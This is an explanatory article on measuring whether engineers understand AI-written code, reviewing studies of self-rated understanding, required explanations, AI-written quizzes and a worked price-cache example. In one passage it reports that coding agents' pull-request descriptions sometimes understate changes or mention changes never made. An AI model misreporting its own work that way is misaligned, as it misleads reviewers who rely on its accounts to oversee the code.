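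The average rating was 3.38 out of 7 at first, 2.79 after the explanations and 2.54 after the diagnostic questions. Ratings fell more after the explanations, but the diagnostic questions might have lowered them just as much if they had come first. No group gave repeated ratings without explaining anything, so some of the drop could have happened anyway, as it did among people who only copied a text in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues.

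After explaining, those who sketched lowered their ratings by 0.70 points and those who wrote lowered theirs by 0.49. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but the p-value overstates the evidence because the analysis treated 538 pairs of ratings from only 78 people as independent. A few sketchers who lowered all their ratings would have counted about seven times each. The ratings also included the four technologies that nobody had explained.

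Because a larger correction isn't always more accurate, Muntwiler and Eppler also graded the explanations and compared the grades with people's later ratings. The two matched for 68% of the sketches and 57% of the written explanations. Sketchers corrected 42 of the 66 ratings that had started too high, and writers corrected 30 of 76.

However, the two groups already differed before they explained anything. By the same grades, 67% of the writers' first ratings were too high, compared with 55% of the sketchers'. Assignment to the groups was random, so these shares should have been similar. Perhaps the sketchers happened to know more, or the graders gave more credit for a sketch than for a text. Sketching looks promising, but this experiment doesn't establish that it is better than writing.

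Drawing a bicycle barely changed how people in Lawson's study rated their own understanding, perhaps because a sketch shows missing parts more clearly than wrong connections. A manager who draws several computers and labels them "blockchain" can see that she hasn't drawn anything to keep their records in agreement. But someone who draws a bicycle chain around both wheels may not notice the mistake, because nothing looks missing.

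### From a lower rating to a different decision

In a second experiment, Muntwiler and Eppler tested whether correcting a self-rating affects people's decisions. They showed 117 managers part of a television programme in which a wireless earbud start-up sought investors and one investor offered $4 million for the whole company. The managers said how much they would invest, up to $5 million, and rated how well they understood how wireless earbuds work. About half then explained in writing how the earbuds work and rated their understanding again. Finally, all the managers again said how much they would invest.

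| Managers | First investment | Final investment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't explain | $1,850,000 | $1,684,426 | $165,574 |
| Explained and corrected their rating | $2,091,666 | $1,160,416 | $931,250 |
| Explained and didn't correct their rating | $1,837,500 | $1,684,375 | $153,125 |

Managers who corrected their rating reduced their investment about six times as much as the others. But Muntwiler and Eppler couldn't control who corrected their rating, only who was asked to explain, and managers who are willing to revise a rating may also be more willing to revise an investment. Comparing everyone who explained with everyone who didn't is fairer. The published statistics imply that 24 of the 56 managers who explained corrected their ratings. That makes the average reduction for all 56 roughly $490,000, still about three times that of the managers who didn't explain.

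The managers only said what they would invest, and there is no evidence that investing less was wiser, since the start-up might have been a bargain. Similarly, an engineer who becomes less sure that she understands a component may delay a faulty change or a good one.

She may also become more willing to take advice. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) found in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* that people gave economists' opinions more weight than the general public's only if they had first tried to explain how something works.

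### Noticing what is missing, but not what is wrong

Explaining something leads people to correct their rating of their own understanding only if they notice a problem with the explanation. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, students estimated that their explanations covered 43% of everything that could be included, and that 59% of what they wrote was correct. Students who thought they had left out big, important parts lowered their ratings more. Leaving out small details made no clear difference, and neither did students' estimates of their accuracy.

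Estimates of accuracy and completeness tended to rise and fall together, so the experiment can't fully separate the two. But the result suggests a serious weakness of self-explanation. If an engineer explains the payment component without getting stuck but gets part of it wrong, nothing prompts her to lower her rating.

Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, repeated part of this work with 133 students. Students' own judgments of their explanations' completeness again predicted how far their ratings fell, but the number of causal links they had written did not, once the analysis allowed for differences between students. People seem to respond more to how complete an explanation feels than to what is in it.

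Wilson mainly wanted to find out how long the correction lasts. The students explained six household devices and came back 7 to 10 days later. Their ratings of how well they understood those devices had risen slightly but were still well below their first ratings. A single session of explaining can therefore lower people's self-ratings for at least a week.

It is less clear what the students had retained. When they returned, they also rated six devices that hadn't been part of the first session, such as a humidifier and a vacuum cleaner. They gave these an average of 2.91 out of 7, not reliably different from the 3.13 they gave the devices they had explained. They may have become more modest about devices in general instead of remembering what they didn't know about zippers. The new devices might also be less familiar, which can't be ruled out because everyone who rated them had taken part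 in the first session.

About one student in six had looked up at least one of the devices during the week, and Wilson excluded those ratings from the analysis. For an engineer, looking up the device would be the best result, because it can fill the gap in understanding that the exercise was meant to find.

### Testing understanding against the code

A manager can measure an engineer's understanding without self-ratings by checking what she says or does against the code. The simplest way is to ask her to predict what the code will do in a particular case, and then run it. The manager can also ask a change question, about what would happen if some part of the code were different, and check the answer by making the change. Neither method needs an expert grader. But the question must be diagnostic, meaning that an engineer who doesn't understand the mechanism is unlikely to answer it correctly,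 and writing such a question takes knowledge of the mechanism.

An explanation can cover more ground than a few questions, but somebody has to grade it. Qiao and colleagues graded developers' explanations of their solutions on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Grade | What the explanation does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't say how the solution works |
| 1 | Gets a central mechanism wrong, such as what triggers the behaviour |
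| 2 | Contains an important error, leaves out the central mechanism or covers only minor parts |
| 3 | Explains the central mechanism correctly, but in little detail or only narrowly |
| 4 | Explains several mechanisms specifically and covers much of the change |

The graders compared each explanation with the submitted code, so a developer couldn't get full marks by describing how such programs usually work. A developer could explain very well how to prevent double charges and still get a 1 if her own component did it differently.

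The three AI graders' agreement on this scale was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers had refined the scale on the same answers until the graders agreed, so agreement might be lower on new answers. Qiao and colleagues suggest that code reviewers could ask developers to explain a central mechanism, point to the relevant changes or predict what would happen in an unusual case, but nobody has tested whether this helps in everyday work.

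Looking for planted faults is closer to an engineer's job. Oertel and colleagues used small faults in small programs that people could search in a few minutes. In a real system, somebody has to prepare a separate copy, choose faults that matter, and keep them from reaching customers. People who remember the original code can also notice what changed, which won't help them find a fault that was there from the start.

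Extending the code without AI help is the most demanding test and the hardest to interpret. An engineer may succeed because she understands the component, because she is a good programmer in general, or because the code is well organized.

It also matters who extends the code. In an experiment reported by Borg (2025) with 151 participants, mostly professional developers, some added a feature to a web application with or without AI help, and others then extended the results without AI. The second group's work showed no significant difference between code written with AI and code written without it. This is evidence about how easy the code is to work on, but it doesn't show whether the people who wrote it with AI understood it, because other people extended it.

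### Explaining code before merging it

In medicine, "teach-back" means asking patients to say in their own words what they have just been told, then explaining again whatever they misunderstood, so it teaches as well as tests. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) adapted the idea to AI-written code.

The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding courses who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use. They had 90 minutes to build a program for choosing courses. One third worked by hand, one third used an AI assistant freely, and one third used the same assistant but had to explain its code before adding it to their program.

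Whenever people in the last group tried to add a block of AI-written code, a window opened where they had to explain its causal logic and how it handled "state updates", which are changes to the data the program keeps track of. A second AI model graded the answer from 1 to 5. Saying that clicking a button adds a course would earn a 1, while explaining how parts of the code interact would earn a 3, the passing score. Anyone who scored lower received a few guiding questions and had to try again.

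Sankaranarayanan then took the AI tools away and put a bug in each participant's program. The program no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the screen and vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | By hand | AI used freely | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the working program | 65% | 92% | 89% |
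| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

People who had to explain the code were far more likely to repair it than those who used AI freely, and they still took less time to build a much better program than those who worked by hand. A typical participant spent about 14 minutes on the explanations, or roughly two minutes on each.

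The main reason for caution is that the explanations were about state updates and the fault broke one. One sample answer that the grading guide counted as a pass even described how the program waits for the database before updating the list of courses. Participants had in effect practised for the final test. They might have done no better than the others if the fault had been in the code that detects clashing timetables.

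The experiment is also better evidence that explaining builds understanding than that explaining measures it. Everyone in the explanation group had to pass before adding code, yet 10 of the 26 couldn't repair the fault. They needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass and got hints after every failure, so some may have passed just by following hints. The software kept the grades but not the explanations, so nobody can recheck the AI model's grading. Participants also never rated their own understanding, so the experiment can't show whether explaining made them better judges of it.

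The six free users who repaired the fault had voluntarily asked the assistant for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times among those who failed. The six may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. Required explanations were unpopular at first, and 72% of the people who had to write them described the window as annoying or an obstacle.

### Quizzes written by AI

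*Understanding is the new bottleneck* (Litt, 2026) describes a voluntary version. Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, has an AI system write a document about each change that a coding agent makes. The document starts with background on the existing system and the purpose of the change, then goes through the code in a sensible order, and ends with a five-question quiz. Litt won't send code to other people without passing the quiz, and follows the same rule when reviewing theirs.

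The quiz is meant as a "speed regulator", because an agent can otherwise make changes faster than a person can follow. Litt expects agents to become good at checking their own work, but thinks people will still need to understand that work to have ideas about what to build next. The quiz is one engineer's habit, and no one has tested whether it works.

If an AI system misunderstands a change, the document and quiz it writes may contain the same mistake, and an engineer who learned that mistake would get full marks. Running the code doesn't have this weakness. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' descriptions sometimes understate a change or mention changes that the agent never made. Only 1.7% of the pull requests were badly inconsistent, but a quiz based on one of their descriptions would hide the problem. Litt also reads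 the code, which reduces this risk.

Some tools make a quiz compulsory. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a tool that sends the changed code to Claude, generates multiple-choice questions and blocks the change until the developer answers them. Basing the questions on the code instead of a description of it removes one source of error, but the changed lines alone may not show how they affect the rest of the system.

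Making a quiz compulsory also gives people a reason to cheat. Litt takes the quiz to learn, so having an AI system answer it would be pointless. An engineer who only wants her change approved can copy the questions into a chat assistant and paste back the answers. She can also have the assistant write an explanation for her, so a polished one may be a sign that she didn't write it. A short conversation in which she has to answer follow-up questions is harder to fake, but it takes a colleague's time.

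In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-written code. Testing people's understanding of every change would take even more time, so a team would have to test only the changes where a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

Reviewers want more than a working program and a good description. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents considered passing tests and plausible explanations insufficient on their own. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 41.8% of reviewers required evidence that a known person would maintain AI-written code before reviewing it. This requirement is sensible, but a promise to maintain code, like a sign-off, doesn't show that the person could repair it.

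AI companies have added features that might help close the gap between what people produce and what they understand. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Claude Code has a mode that leaves small pieces of a program for the developer to write, and ChatGPT has one that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. No one has tested whether either mode closes the gap.

### Comparing the formats

| Format | What it shows | Cost | How it can mislead |
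|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating of the mechanism | How well she thinks she understands it | Seconds | She may rate function instead, or rely on a feeling |
| Predicted test score | Her bias, once she takes the test | Seconds, plus the test | The result depends on how hard the test is |
| Explanation or sketch, then a new rating | Gaps that she notices herself | Minutes | A fluent but wrong account leaves the rating high |
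| Explanation graded against the code | Whether her account is true of this code | Minutes, plus a grader | AI may have written it, or she may understand more than she can put into words |
| Prediction or change question | Whether she can work out what the code does | Minutes, plus writing the question | A poor question needs only the summary, and AI can answer it |
| Planted fault | Whether she can find what is wrong | Preparation and a safe copy | She may remember the original code, or miss the fault through inattention |
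| Extension without AI | Whether she can build on the code | An hour or more | General skill or well-organized code may be the reason she succeeds |
| AI-written quiz | Whether she took in the change as the AI system sees it | A few minutes | The quiz may be wrong, and AI can answer it |

The formats in the first three rows help people judge their own understanding, but a manager learns little from them without a test. The others can measure understanding, but each covers only part of it, so using two or three together is safer. For example, someone who has memorized a summary may explain the code well and still fail to find a fault in it.

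### An example: a cache for prices

Suppose a coding agent writes a cache for the online shop. A cache keeps copies of data so that a program doesn't have to fetch it from a slow database every time. The agent's summary says that prices are "cached for ten minutes", and the code works as follows:

1. When a customer opens a product page, the code looks for a stored copy of the price.
2. If there is a copy and it is less than ten minutes old, the customer sees the copy.
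3. Otherwise, the code fetches the price from the database, stores it together with the current time, and shows it to the customer.

Nothing deletes old copies. The code checks how old a copy is only when somebody opens the page.

The engineer and a colleague have both read the summary and the code. Their manager gives them a test with ten marks: four for an explanation, three for a change question and three for a planted fault. They have to work from memory until the last part, and they can't use AI. The scores in this example are invented.

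Before starting, the engineer predicts that she will get 8 marks, and her colleague predicts 6.

The engineer explains that the cache keeps each price for ten minutes, then deletes it and loads a new one. Her explanation is clear and sounds complete, but it is wrong about what makes the code fetch a new price. On the scale used by Qiao and colleagues, it earns 1 mark. She hasn't noticed anything missing, so she still expects 8. Her colleague writes that the code compares two times when a customer opens the page, but he can't remember what it does if there is no stored copy. He gets 2 marks and lowers his prediction to 4.

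The manager has to choose the next question carefully. Suppose the code stored a price at 12:00 and the shop changed the price at 12:03. If the manager asked which price a customer would see at 12:05 and at 12:14, the engineer would correctly say the old one and then the new one, even though her explanation is wrong. Asking whether the old price is still in memory at 12:30 if nobody has opened the page since 12:05 would reveal more. It is still there, but by the engineer's account it would be gone. The difference could matter in a shop with millions of products, because unneeded copies would fill up the memory.

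The manager decides on a change question. If the code also reset a copy's stored time whenever a customer saw that copy, and customers opened the page at 12:05, 12:14 and 12:23, which price would each of them see? All three would see the old price, because each view resets the stored time and the copy never counts as more than nine minutes old. The most popular products would keep outdated prices the longest. The engineer imagines that the copy is deleted at 12:10, so she answers "old, new, new" and gets 1 mark, while her colleague gets all 3.

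For the last part, the manager plants a fault in a separate copy of the program. When the code replaces an expired price, it now keeps the old stored time instead of recording the new one. Once a price has expired, every later copy of it looks expired too, so the code goes back to the database on every visit. Customers still see the right prices, and tests that check only prices pass. The manager tells both engineers that the database is almost as busy as it was before the cache existed, and lets them look at the code. Each engineer earns one mark for recognizing that the code isn't reusing its stored prices, one for finding the faulty line, and one for explaining why the tests pass.

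The engineer sees that the copies aren't being reused, but she looks for something that deletes them too early and finds nothing. Her colleague checks where the stored time comes from and finds the fault.

| | Engineer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 8 | 6 |
| Explanation (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Prediction after explaining | 8 | 4 |
| Change question (out of 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Planted fault (out of 3) | 1 | 3 |
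| Total score | 3 | 8 |

The engineer overestimated her score by 5 marks, and explaining the cache did not correct this. Her colleague underestimated his by 2 marks at first and by 4 after explaining. If the manager had asked them both to explain and then relied on their new predictions, she would have put the wrong person in charge of the cache.

The total depends on which tasks are chosen. If only the explanation had been marked, the two would have been one mark apart. The engineer's wrong answers are more useful to her than the total, because they all come from one mistaken belief, that something deletes the prices after ten minutes. She can correct it by rereading three steps of code.
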